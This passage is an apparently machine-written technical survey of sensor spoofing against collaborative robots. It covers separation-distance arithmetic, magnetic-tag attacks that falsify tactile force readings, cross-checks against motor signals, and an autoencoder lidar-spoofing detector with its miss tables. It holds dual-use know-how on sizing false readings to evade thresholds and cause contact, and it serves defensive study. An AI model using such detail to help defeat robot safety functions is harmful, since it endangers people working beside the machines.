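# Sensor spoofing attacks on robots that work near people, and how detectors of such attacks are tested

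## How robots near people use position, proximity and force sensors

Sensor spoofing makes a sensor, or the data link behind it, report a false but plausible value. It is a particular concern for collaborative robots (cobots), usually arms, which share a workspace with people and have no fence around them. A fence protects people even if the robot's sensors are wrong. Without one, protection depends on measuring where the arm is, how far away people are and whether the arm is touching anything. An attacker who falsifies those measurements can leave the robot moving fast towards someone, or pressing against them, without changing its program.

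One common defence against sensor spoofing is an anomaly detector, a program that learns or models normal behaviour and raises an alarm when data depart from it. The more harm a false reading can do before the alarm, the better the detector needs to be. That harm depends on which sensor the attacker spoofs and how the robot uses its readings.

### What the sensors measure

Joint encoders measure the angle of each joint. The controller calculates the tool's position from those angles and the known lengths of the arm's segments, and its speed from the change between readings. An error of one degree at the shoulder of an arm stretched out to 0.8 m shifts the tool by about 1.4 cm, and the shift grows with reach. Kianoush, Savazzi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* that the distance a robot must keep from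 a person depends on the position and speed of both. A false joint reading can therefore make the calculated distance wrong, even though encoders don't detect people.

Laser scanners and time-of-flight cameras measure how far away a person is, many of them by sending out light and timing its echo. A safety scanner usually sweeps a single horizontal plane, while a time-of-flight camera covers a whole scene at once. Light travels about 0.30 m in a nanosecond and covers the distance to the person twice, so an echo that arrives two nanoseconds late makes the person appear 0.30 m further away than they are. Optical devices also work less well in dust or fumes, or when something blocks their view. For that reason, Kianoush and colleagues built a platform that combines WiFi signals, 122 GHz radars, a 100 GHz imaging camera and infrared sensors to count and locate workers in a robot cell.

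Force, torque and tactile sensors detect contact. A force sensor at the wrist measures the push on the tool. Torque sensors in the joints measure twist, which the controller can use to infer a push elsewhere on the arm. A tactile skin detects pressure on the areas it covers. Some tactile sensors work magnetically, which makes them vulnerable to hidden magnetic tags.

### The two safety modes

Two ways of protecting people near a robot need these readings continuously. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops when a person comes closer than a computed distance. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. Both appear in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that supplemented ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*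 (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) also describes the specification's two simpler modes. In a monitored stop, the robot stays stopped for as long as a person is in the shared area. In hand guiding, the arm moves only as the operator leads it.

A single cell may switch between modes. Gleirscher and colleagues worked out safety requirements for a spot-welding cell in which an operator and a robot exchange workpieces through a shared hand-over area. If the operator approaches that area while the robot is bringing a workpiece there, the robot must change to power and force limiting. If someone enters the cell itself while the robot is moving, the welding machine must switch off and the robot must change to speed and separation monitoring. Both changes depend on detecting a person, so a false reading that nobody is there leaves the robot in its normal working mode, with the force limit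 inactive when contact occurs.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe speed and separation monitoring in two working factory cells. A horizontal laser scanner supervises an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when a person enters the protective field and runs at full nominal speed when the warning field is clear. While a person is in the warning field, the robot's speed falls linearly as they approach, reaching half speed when they are halfway across. If the scanner overestimates the person's distance, the robot moves too fast in the warning field and stops too late.

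In power and force limiting, lightweight components and flexible surfaces soften a blow whatever the sensors read, so an attacker cannot defeat them by spoofing. Touch-sensitive and force-feedback control depend on accurate readings. Suppose the force limit is 100 N and a sensor reads 30 N too low. The controller would not detect that the limit had been reached until the force on the person was 130 N. A robot too weak to push beyond the limit would avoid this danger even with a corrupted sensor, which is one argument for limiting the hardware as well as the software.

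ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, revised ISO 10218 in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation. Together they include most of ISO/TS 15066. They drop the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative, which can depend on the scanner beside the arm or the tool it holds, such as a knife. Researchers and sales brochures still use the word "cobot". Part 2 puts the separation distance for speed and separation monitoring in its own binding annex and the contact limits in an advisory one. Both parts cover industrial sites and exclude medical robots, household robots and service robots among the public.

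### The separation distance

The protective distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment a person reaches the boundary and the moment the robot stands still. In the form that Bajrami and colleagues use, with the braking terms written out separately, it is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + B + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, set to the worst-case 1.6 m/s from ISO 13855. The reaction time $t_r$ runs from the person's arrival at the boundary until the brakes engage, and includes the scanner's response time and the controller's cycle time. The stopping time $t_s$ runs from then until the robot is still. The person keeps walking through both periods, which gives the first term. The robot moves at its full speed $v_r$ during the reaction time and then covers a braking distance $B$. The margin $C$ allows for measurement error and for the part of a body that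 can reach into the field before the scanner detects it.

For example, if a robot moving at 1.0 m/s takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, it might travel 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. In the same 0.4 s, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m. With margins totalling 0.15 m, the required distance between them is 1.04 m.

If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.30 m, the system orders braking when the reading falls to 1.04 m, but the true gap is then 0.74 m. The person and robot would together close 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m before the robot stopped, so they touch. If the robot slows at a constant rate, contact comes about 0.31 s after the reading reaches 1.04 m, with the robot still moving at roughly 0.29 m/s. An error of about 0.78 m would bring contact before the brakes engaged.

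The example is a worst case, in which the person walks straight at the robot and no warning-field ramp has slowed the arm beforehand. Someone standing still would be safe, because the robot alone covers only 0.25 m of the 0.74 m. But the formula is meant for the worst case, where a false reading that is off by more than the 0.15 m margin leads to contact, and ordinary measurement error already uses part of that margin.

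A false robot speed can have the same effect as a false distance, even when the distance sensor is accurate. With the same braking force, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs a separation of only about 0.64 m. If the system recalculates the required separation as the arm moves, and falsified joint readings indicate 0.5 m/s when the true speed is 1.0 m/s, it will allow a separation of 0.64 m when the robot and person need 0.89 m to avoid touching.

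Real cells often have more room than the formula requires, and some of that extra room would absorb a spoofed reading. But large fields also detect people who are only walking past, and each detection interrupts work with a stop and a restart. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where operators went over several shifts and found that one cell's safety distance could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The 0.31 m reduction is about the size of the error in the example. The standard's distance assumes that sensor error stays within tolerance, so a cell trimmed close to the minimum has less room to absorb a spoofed reading.

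### Which readings can stop the robot

The effect of a spoofed reading depends heavily on whether a certified safety function uses it. The cells of Bajrami and colleagues contain both kinds of sensor. The laser scanner is part of the safety chain, along with the safety controller and brakes, so an attacker who fooled it could prevent the robot from stopping. The depth camera that recorded the operators is outside what Bajrami and colleagues call the "safety-rated signal path". Fooling it would produce a bad recommendation, which an engineer would review before anyone changed the cell. The companies involved required this separation before allowing the camera into a working cell.

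Laser scanners and light curtains have their own product standard, IEC 61496, and pressure-sensitive protective devices have ISO 13856. ISO refers to both standards in Part 2, so a maker can certify such a device separately as a safety product. A tactile skin may be one of these safety devices, or it may only help a gripper hold fragile objects such as eggs.

The type of an encoder or force sensor is not enough to tell whether it belongs to a robot's safety chain; that requires the documentation of the particular robot. In Part 1, ISO lists speed-limit monitoring and monitored standstill among the robot's safety functions, and a robot can hardly perform either without measuring joint motion. Power and force limiting can also be a function of the robot itself. The joint readings used for these functions belong to the safety chain, but certification covers the whole function, not just the sensor.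 The same model of encoder may also be used for ordinary motion control, and a force sensor that an integrator bolts to the wrist for polishing may be used only for that control.

Falsified data used for ordinary control can still send the arm to the wrong place at the wrong speed. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the camera images that reach learned robot controllers to make the robot break limits on distance, speed and collision drawn from ISO/TS 15066. They tested two controllers on nine scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 52% of cases in the most serious category, where the robot handles a dangerous tool, and in 67% and 50% of cases in the two less serious categories. An independent scanner with a separate connection to the brakes might have stopped some of those movements. The success rates measure only the controller's actions, so they don't show how many movements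 such a scanner would have stopped.

Using an uncertified sensor in place of a certified one is more awkward. The platform of Kianoush and colleagues estimates the distance between worker and robot to keep it above the protective minimum. It sends its readings over a wireless network to a local server and then to a cloud service, which returns the results to the applications that subscribe to them. This design makes good use of cheap sensors, but it also passes a safety-relevant distance through several machines where someone could change it.

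### What the rules require against tampering

Safety standards were developed mainly to address accidental failure, and much of the 2025 revision still concerns it. *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains the new target for safety functions of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous running. The target is sensible for accidental faults such as a worn bearing or a broken wire, but it does not measure resistance to deliberate attack, so a sensor can meet it comfortably and still be easy to fool.

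One change may even make spoofing a little easier. The 2011 edition required redundancy by default, meaning a design that tolerates a single fault. According to ELE Times, the new edition accepts a single channel with good self-diagnosis if it meets the failure target, partly so that makers can use newer technology such as 3D time-of-flight sensors. Diagnostics designed to detect broken components may not detect a working component that reports a false value. A disagreement between two independent sensors would at least provide a clue, but the old rule did not guarantee this, since both channels might read the same magnet or reflected beam.

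The revision adds cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to ISO's foreword to Part 1. ELE Times reports that the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to IEC TS 63074, which in turn refers to the IEC 62443 series for industrial control systems. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443, and reports that the working group is preparing further guidance, ISO 20218-3, because ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity only to a limited extent.

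There are also rules for safety data on a network, which the 2011 edition lacked. They focus on the "black channel" approach, in which designers treat the network as unreliable and have the devices at each end check every message. These checks catch lost, delayed and garbled messages. They can miss a forged message unless the protocol also proves who sent it, because an attacker who knows the format can compute a valid checksum.

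Physical interference gets less attention. The scope of the European edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes hazards from severe conditions beyond the manufacturer's specifications, such as strong magnetic fields. This exclusion was presumably written with factory environments in mind, not deliberate sabotage.

On paper, the new EU Machinery Regulation (published on EUR-Lex) goes further. Its section "Protection against corruption" requires makers to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software. A separate section requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.

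These provisions seem to clearly cover altered sensor data when a safety function relies on it. How they apply to physical spoofing is less clear, because a magnet or a stray laser beam corrupts neither software nor stored data and need not touch any hardware that gives access to them. The requirement on control systems fits better, since it refers to external influences in general, but whether it applies depends largely on what counts as reasonably foreseeable. Published demonstrations of an attack would presumably make that attack more foreseeable.

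The Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Phoenix Contact's *Safety meets Cybersecurity*, but the standards meant to support it are running late, so robot makers have only partial technical guidance on how to comply. The European edition of Part 1 still maps its clauses onto the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces, and the mapping in ISO does not list the cybersecurity clause in the row for control systems. The draft of a dedicated standard, EN 50742, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), addresses the Regulation's section on corruption and the associated control-system requirements, but excludes the safety of control systems as such. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists it as a final draft.

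### How an attacker gets a false reading into the robot

An attacker can physically interfere with what a sensor measures, by shining light into a scanner or placing a magnet near a magnetic touch sensor. The attacker can also alter the sensor's data on its way to the controller, which is called false data injection when a chosen error is added to the true data. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, place sensor spoofing in the physical domain and contrast it with the manipulation of digital inputs. The broader usage of the term includes both, because the controller receives the same false reading either way.

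The defences, however, protect against different attacks. Encryption and authentication protect data in transit, but they don't help when a sensor accurately measures a scene that an attacker has altered. Comparing a sensor's readings with those from a second kind of sensor can expose physical interference, but this may fail if an intruder on the network can alter both sets of readings. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid robots and found concrete countermeasures for several sensor attacks. They add that researchers generally test those countermeasures against one type of attack at a time, not against coordinated attacks on several sensors.

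False readings can hide a person or a contact, or report one that isn't there. Hiding one is the more obvious danger, because the robot may then fail to slow down or to detect that it is pressing someone against a fixture. A false report of a person usually stops the robot, which interrupts production and, if it happens often enough, may tempt staff to bypass the safeguard. But an arm in hand-guiding mode moves when somebody pushes it, so a false force reading could set it moving when nobody has pushed it.

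It has not been established whether an attack of this kind has ever injured someone beside a cobot. Surve and colleagues report no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoid robots, but their review excluded industrial automation without humanoid features, so it does not settle the question for factory arms. Gleirscher and colleagues reproduce a list of five classes of robot attack from the security company Trend Micro. The list includes operator injury as a possible effect of two classes, altering the robot's state and altering the state that the user perceives.

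A real attack might be hard to recognise, because the logs would contain plausible values and investigators could easily blame the accident on a faulty sensor. In 2020 Gleirscher and colleagues knew of no published work on forensics for cobots. The evidence-gathering duties in the Machinery Regulation should help if an attacker has changed software, but probably less if the attacker has only held something in front of a scanner.

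### How to score a detector

Some intrusion detectors look for signatures, which are known patterns of misbehaviour. Anomaly detectors look for departures from normal behaviour, so their supporters hope they will catch unseen attacks, meaning kinds of attack that nobody used to train, tune or select the detector. Gleirscher and colleagues call the extent of this ability controversial. An anomaly detector can catch an unseen attack only if the attack looks different from normal behaviour at the level of detail the detector examines, and it may not.

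Most anomaly detectors reduce each moment's data to a score. A simple score is the residual, the difference between a measured value and a model's prediction. If the model expects a joint at 42.0° and the encoder reports 42.6°, the residual is 0.6°. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented for illustration and assume ten readings a second, 900 samples of normal work and ten attacks of ten samples each.

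| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way (100 samples) | 70 detections | 30 misses |
| Normal work (900 samples) | 18 false alarms | 882 correctly quiet |

The detection rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked samples, that raise an alarm. Here it is 70% of attacked samples. If the 30 misses are the first three samples of each of the ten attacks, every attack eventually raises an alarm, and the detection rate is 100% of attacks. Both figures correctly describe the same detector, so a detection rate is of little use unless it is clear whether it counts attacks or samples.

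The false-alarm rate is either the share of normal samples that raise an alarm (2% in the table) or the number of false alarms per hour of normal work. The two measures can give very different impressions, since at ten readings a second, 2% is about 720 alarmed samples an hour. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

The threshold also limits how large an error an attacker can introduce without raising an alarm. Suppose a detector compares the scanner with a second distance sensor and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 0.35 m. The 0.30 m error in the worked example would never trigger it, although that error is enough for contact. An attack designed to keep the score below the threshold is called a stealthy attack. To cover the worst case in that example, the threshold would have to be 0.15 m or lower, but then ordinary disagreement between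 the two sensors might trigger alarms.

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm, which is 0.3 s for the detector in the table. If the alarm triggers the robot's stop, this delay adds to the reaction time in the separation formula. In the worked example, the person and robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so each tenth of a second of delay uses up 0.26 m. With a 0.3 s delay, they close 0.78 m before the alarm and a further 0.89 m before the robot stops. If an attack hides the person completely and begins when they are walking toward the robot from less than 1.67 m away, the two will make contact even though the detector detects the attack.

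## False force readings caused by hidden magnets

A delay in stopping also matters after contact, because the force on whatever the robot is touching keeps rising until the robot stops. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made robots stop too early or too late by sticking a thin magnetic tag on the object the robots were about to touch. They presented the attack at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026.

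A magnetic tag changes the magnetic field that a touch sensor measures, while the sensor's electronics and data link work as designed. The attacker needs brief access to the object or its packaging, for instance in a parcel depot, but no access to the robot or its software. An ordinary label can hide the tag.

### How a magnetic touch sensor measures force

A magnetic touch sensor has a small magnet inside a soft pad. Several magnetometers under the pad measure the strength and direction of the magnetic field. Pressing on the pad squashes it and moves the magnet towards the magnetometers, while dragging the pad's surface moves the magnet sideways. The field of a small magnet weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so even a slight movement changes the readings. Software converts the readings into a force using a formula that the maker fitted against a reference force gauge.

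The magnetometers also pick up outside fields, such as those of the Earth and of nearby motors. Le Signor, Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Mass-Manufacturable 3D Magnetic Force Sensor for Robotic Grasping and Slip Detection*, describe a sensor from the chip maker Melexis that removes them by subtraction. It has four magnetometers at the corners of a 2 mm square, and the software subtracts the average of the four readings from each one:

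$$B_i' = B_i - \bar{B}$$

Each reading $B_i$ is the sum of the field $M_i$ from the sensor's own magnet and the outside field $E_i$. The subtraction therefore leaves

$$B_i' = (M_i - \bar{M}) + (E_i - \bar{E})$$

If the outside field is the same at all four magnetometers, the second bracket is zero and the outside field cancels out. The first bracket remains because the sensor's own magnet is so close that its field differs sharply from one magnetometer to the next.

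Subtraction works well against the interference it was designed for. Redeweb's *Multi-pixel magnetic sensing gives robots a smooth touch* describes a test in which engineers placed an earlier prototype between two coils that produced an outside field of up to 2 millitesla, about as strong as the field 3 cm from a household appliance. With subtraction, the error was at most 0.3% of the sensor's 3.5 N range, or about 0.01 N, compared with up to 20%, or 0.7 N, without it. The engineers also brought a magnet near a robot hand holding a balloon. Without subtraction, the hand released or crushed the balloon, depending on the magnet's polarity, but with it the hand held the balloon properly while the magnet approached to within a few centimetres. Neither test covered a magnet touching the sensor.

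### Why a nearby magnet defeats the subtraction

Le Signor and colleagues say their method works only if the outside source is much further away than 2 mm, the spacing of the magnetometers. If one magnetometer is 100 mm from an outside magnet and its neighbour is 102 mm away, the cube law means the neighbour measures a field 94% as strong, so subtracting one reading from the other leaves about 6% of the interference. At 10 mm and 12 mm, the neighbour measures a field only 58% as strong, so 42% of the interference remains. The field is also a thousand times stronger at 10 mm than at 100 mm. The interference left after subtraction is therefore about 7,000 times larger, and the software converts it into a force that nobody is applying.

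Zhang and colleagues compared two commercial sensors, a palm sensor from PaXini and one from XELA Robotics, by placing everyday electronics and then a small magnet about 10 mm away. The magnet caused a false force reading on both. A pair of earbuds had a stronger field than the magnet, but neither they nor the other electronics had a lasting effect on the PaXini sensor. The electronics caused false readings 5.8 to 7.7 times as large on the XELA sensor. All the objects were at the same distance, so distance alone doesn't explain why the weaker magnet had more effect. A likely reason is that an earbud's magnet is deeper inside its case, so its field is more even at the sensor.

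The same problem can arise by accident. In *Deformable In-Hand Slip-Aware Tactile Sensor with Integrated Velocity Sensing* (2026), two magnetic sensors facing each other in a gripper produced up to 1.59 N of false force. A correction based on the position of the gripper's fingers cut this to 0.13 N. The correction depends on knowing where the interfering magnets are at every moment, which engineers would not know for a tag that a stranger had hidden on a parcel.

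### The box and the vase

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues fitted the PaXini palm sensor inside the gripper of a small robot arm, which had to pick up a paper box and move it. The controller tightened or loosened the gripper to keep the normal force, which presses straight into the sensor, between 1.3 and 2 N, roughly the weight of a 130 to 200 g object. After five readings in a row within this range, which took about 0.1 s, the arm carried the box away. In 20 trials without a tag, it succeeded every time without damaging the box.

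In a normal run, the gripper touched the box after about 5 s and reached the required force at 6.5 s. When a tag raised the reading, the sensor registered force while the gripper was still closing, and the reading reached the required level at 4.5 s. The arm then moved without a firm hold and dropped the box. When a tag lowered the reading, the gripper kept closing until about 9 s and crushed the box.

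The second experiment used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with the sensor on the back of its hand. The robot moved its arm slowly towards a vase, without using vision, and was supposed to stop and draw back when the normal force reached a threshold of 1.5 to 2.0 N. It did so in all 20 trials without a tag. Normally, it touched the vase at about 2.5 s and the reading reached the threshold at 2.7 s. When a tag raised the reading, it reached the threshold at 2.3 s, and the robot retreated before touching anything. When a tag lowered the reading, the robot kept pushing, and the vase toppled at about 4.7 s, two seconds after the robot should have stopped.

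The false forces can be large compared with these thresholds. In separate measurements, Zhang and colleagues found that one small magnet could produce about 4.2 N of false normal force. If a tag lowered the reading by that much, a gripper would have to press with about 5.5 N before the sensor registered 1.3 N.

### How often the attack worked

The success rate above 95% in the paper's abstract comes from a further test on the arm. Zhang and colleagues moved the grasping position away from the tag in 1 mm steps, up to 11 mm in each of four directions, with 20 trials at each offset. The success rate stayed above 95% for offsets up to 8 mm and fell at 9 mm. With 20 trials, the rate can change only in steps of 5 percentage points, so a rate above 95% at any one offset means that all 20 trials succeeded, and 20 is still a small sample.

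In all of those trials, the attack raised the force readings. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many attacked runs they made for the crushed box or for either outcome with the vase, so those results show that the attack can work, but not how often. This gap is important for the safety of people nearby, because lowered readings make a robot press too hard.

An 8 mm tolerance is larger than the positioning errors reported for some robots. Zhang and colleagues note that the UR5e, a common cobot, returns to a position to within 0.03 mm, and that a mobile robot in another group's tests had an average position error below 6 mm. But the attacker must also predict which part of the object the sensor will touch. If a parcel arrives resting on a different side, the gripper may miss the tag.

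With the same magnet at the same distance, PaXini's palm sensor registered 1.53 N, its fingertip sensor 1.31 N and its finger-pad sensor 1.05 N. These were bench measurements, and the robot experiments used only the palm sensor. To produce a chosen false force, an attacker would first have to study the particular sensor model, but could do so on a purchased copy. Zhang and colleagues informed the affected manufacturers and did not publish their complete tag designs.

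Earlier in 2026, Kong, Zhang and Chau (*Phantom Force*) used radio interference to disturb a PaXini fingertip sensor. The measured force averaged 9.2 times the true force, but the effect was very uneven, with a standard deviation of 8.9. They demonstrated a falsely low reading only in simulation, where it fell to almost zero while the gripper held an object with about 35 N of force. Their method needs powered equipment within a centimetre of the sensor, whereas a magnetic tag needs no power and works after the attacker has left.

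### From a box to a person

Magnetic touch sensors are already reaching robots that work near people. Le Signor and colleagues note that XELA's sensors are on sale as accessories for some of the best-selling cobot grippers, and Melexis (2026) is turning its design into fingertip modules for robot hands.

However, the sensors that Zhang and colleagues attacked were not certified safety devices. XELA Robotics' *Product Catalog for 2026* (2026) presents the company's sensor as a way to make assembly and packaging more precise. If a robot's power and force limiting relies on torque measured in its joints, a tag on a workpiece would not affect that protection.

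The danger also depends on how large the false force is relative to the robot's force limit. An error of 4.2 N is large next to a threshold of 2 N. But a robot with a limit of 100 N, as in the earlier example, would stop at about 104 N instead, which makes little difference to the person. So the attack is mainly a threat to delicate handling. Indirect injuries are more plausible, since a robot might drop something heavy or sharp, or close its gripper too hard on a workpiece while someone's fingers are in the way.

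A magnetic tag does not affect optical, capacitive or resistive touch sensors in this way, because they don't use a magnet to measure force. A hand that combines several types of sensor would be vulnerable only through its magnetic sensors, and the effect would depend on how the controller combined the readings.

### Checking touch against the motors

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the touch sensor with other signals the robot already has. When a gripper closes on something solid, its motor draws more current, the torque in the joints rises, and the gripper slows or stops. The controller would accept a contact only if these changes accompanied the touch reading. A high touch reading while the motor drew only its idle current would suggest a false contact, while a low reading from a gripper that had stalled and was drawing more current would suggest that it was already pressing on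 something. If the signals disagreed for several readings in a row, the robot could raise an alarm, ignore the touch sensor or switch to a safe mode.

They describe this defence but did not test it. Their countermeasures section gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay, and sets no thresholds for current or torque. The check looks most promising against falsely high readings, because in both experiments the false force appeared while the gripper or arm was still moving freely. A tag at the fingertip is also unlikely to corrupt the motor signals, since even magnetic current sensors would normally be too far away to be noticeably affected.

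The main difficulty is that motor signals are a poor measure of small forces at the fingertip. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that motor current gives an estimate of the motor's torque, not a direct measurement of the force at the fingers. Joint torque sensors are better, but *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) notes that manufacturers have to build them into the joints and that standard position-controlled arms lack them. The paper adds that distinguishing contact forces from the effects of the arm's own weight and motion requires an accurate model of the arm.

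Under easy conditions, these signals can be precise. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) compared motor current with a joint torque sensor by hanging known weights from a single motor. The typical error was 0.16 Nm for motor current and 0.03 Nm for the torque sensor, or about 0.3 N and 0.06 N at the end of a 0.5 m lever. A complete robot is harder to model. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), force estimates based on motor current were off by up to 5 N. That robot still detected contacts within 9 to 58 ms at speeds up to 0.9 m/s, so the signals can reveal a collision quickly even when they are too coarse to measure a light touch.

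### Soft objects, light touches and hands

When a gripper closes on foam, the foam gives way, so the gripper hardly slows and its motor current rises only a little. The touch sensor might correctly measure 1.5 N while the gripper's speed and motor current show little sign of contact. A strict check would treat this as a false contact, and if the controller then ignored the touch sensor, the gripper would keep closing and crush the foam, even though there was no attack. A looser check could accept a contact when any one of the other signals was consistent with it. But a gripper may also slow down because it is near the end of its programmed movement, which could make a false contact look genuine.

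*CoPRE* (2026), which detects weak contacts from joint signals alone, offers the best available comparison for a light touch. It predicts the torque each joint would have without contact and treats any difference from the measured torque as evidence of contact. Its detection rate reached at least 90% at a resistance of 3.5 N on a low-cost ARX arm and 5.5 N on a G1 humanoid. In the vase experiment, the G1 was supposed to stop at 1.5 to 2.0 N, about a third of the force CoPRE needed on that robot. A check based on joint torque could therefore reject a genuine touch on the vase, and the robot would push the vase over as it did under attack. The check could avoid this by accepting force readings too small for the joints to confirm, but it would then also miss a tag that added 2 N.

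If the robot brushes against someone's fingers, the touch sensor may register a few newtons for a moment while the motor signals barely change, because a hand is soft and the person may pull it away. A strict check would then discard a correct warning that the robot had touched a person. Waiting for confirmation would also delay the robot's response. If the check needed five readings at the rate used in the experiments, it would take 0.1 s, and an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel another 2.5 cm.

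A hand trapped against a fixture is easier to detect because it can't move away, so current and torque rise as the robot pushes. The check would then probably reveal that the touch reading was too low. The force might be several newtons by then, far below a limit such as 100 N.

Near people, it would be safer to stop the robot whenever either the touch sensor or the motor signals indicate contact, even if the other does not. A magnetic tag that raised the readings could still stop the robot every time it handled the tagged object. The robot might also drop what it was carrying, but it would not press harder on anyone.

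### A second touch sensor of a different kind

Another touch sensor can provide a more sensitive comparison than the motors. In *Bio-Skin-Palm*, Guo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a robot palm with magnetic sensors under a layer of force-sensitive resistors, which magnets don't affect. If a magnetic sensor registers more than 0.5 N while the resistive layer detects no contact, the software attributes the reading to an outside field and subtracts it. The palm also has a layer of magnetic shielding, which reduced the error in the worst-affected sensor by 26% but spread the disturbance from 4 of the 15 sensors to 13.

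The software correction was more effective. In tests on three of the sensors, a magnet 1 cm away raised the typical error from 0.23 N to 1.29 N, and the correction reduced it to 0.32 N. But Guo and colleagues addressed ordinary interference, and a hidden tag would be harder to correct for. Their software stops updating its estimate of the outside field once the resistive layer detects contact. A tag on the object would move closer as the pad compressed, so the estimate would be out of date as soon as the robot began to press.

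The correction is also limited to magnetic readings that are too high, so it would do nothing about a tag that lowered the reading. The resistive layer would still respond to real forces above roughly 0.5 N, but with an average error of about 0.8 N. Guo and colleagues suggest switching to the resistive layer automatically whenever the magnetic and resistive readings disagree, but leave this for future work.

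## False distance readings and a detector trained only on normal scans

Checking a touch sensor against a resistive layer or the motors requires a second source of data. A detector can also work with one sensor alone if it learns what that sensor's normal readings look like. In *Auto-encoding Robot State against Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Rivera, Lagraa and colleagues (2019) tried this on laser scanners, which many mobile robots use to avoid obstacles and navigate. Their early study is unusually informative because they published the result of every run, including the misses.

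They simulated small wheeled robots, each with a scanner that measured the distance to the nearest object in 720 directions, six times a second. The scanner had a range of 15 m and returned no value in directions with no object in range. Neighbouring directions were half a degree apart, so a person 0.5 m wide standing 2 m away would account for about 28 distances in each scan.

### How an autoencoder detects a false scan

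The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress normal data and then rebuild it. Normal scans are repetitive, since neighbouring beams usually hit the same wall and each scan closely resembles the one before. The network learns these regularities, which let it rebuild a normal scan from fewer numbers. If a false scan breaks them, the rebuilt version is less accurate. The detector's score is the rebuilding error,

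$$E = \sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is a distance that goes into the network and $y_i$ is the rebuilt version of it.

Rivera and colleagues also gave the network a memory so that it could detect false changes over time. It receives the latest 100 scans, which cover 16.7 s. One part of the network processes the last 10 scans, a second the last 20, and a third all 100. The first two parts react to sudden changes, while the third is mainly for slow ones.

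The network trained only on attack-free scans. Rivera and colleagues then ran the same scans through the finished network and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the error. The detector raises an alarm when

$$|E - \mu| > 3\sigma$$

If the mean were 4.0 and the standard deviation 0.5, for instance, an error above 5.5 or below 2.5 would raise an alarm. The researchers chose this wide margin because they preferred missed attacks to false alarms. That preference suits a robot mapping an empty house better than one working beside people, although frequent false stops also cause problems.

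A network often reconstructs its training data more accurately than new data. An error threshold based on the training scans may therefore be too low for an unfamiliar building, where normal scans could raise false alarms.

The detector had four versions, which compressed each scan of 720 distances to 80, 150, 300 or 600 numbers. Stronger compression saves storage and network traffic but loses detail.

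### Ten attacks in two buildings

Five simulated robots explored a one-storey house and, in a separate simulation, a larger maze. Rivera and colleagues trained the detectors only on data from the house. They then made ten copies of the data from each building and added a different attack to each copy. Each attack started at a random point near the middle of the recording and continued to the end. They tested four detectors on each of the 20 altered recordings, for a total of 80 runs.

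The scaling attack changed every distance by 10%, the smallest percentage that could both cause a collision and trap a robot using standard route-planning software. The fixed-offset attack changed every distance by 5 cm. The rotation attack kept the distances but assigned them to the wrong directions, so the robot misjudged which way it was facing. Two cruder attacks replaced the whole scan, one with zeros and the other with missing values.

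In one replay attack, the robot received its last true scan over and over with a little random noise added, and in the other it received a repeated sequence of scans. Two attacks changed only part of the scan, as an outside laser might. One put false readings into a single sector, and the other imitated a spoofing device near the robot that could alter only the beams passing close to the device. A slow drift attack changed the distances in steps smaller than the normal noise between scans.

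The table gives the detection delay in scans, with the house first and the maze second.

| Attack | 80 numbers | 150 numbers | 300 numbers | 600 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by 10% | missed / missed | 50 / 75 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| Fixed offset of 5 cm | 50 / 50 | 25 / 25 | 15 / 15 | 20 / 20 |
| Rotation | 10 / 20 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Zeros | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
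| Missing values | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Replay of one scan | missed / missed | missed / missed | missed / missed | missed / missed |
| Replay of a sequence | missed / missed | missed / 45 | 45 / 35 | 35 / 25 |
| One sector | 10 / 50 | 10 / 20 | 5 / 20 | 5 / 10 |
| Discrete spoofer | missed / missed | 20 / 50 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
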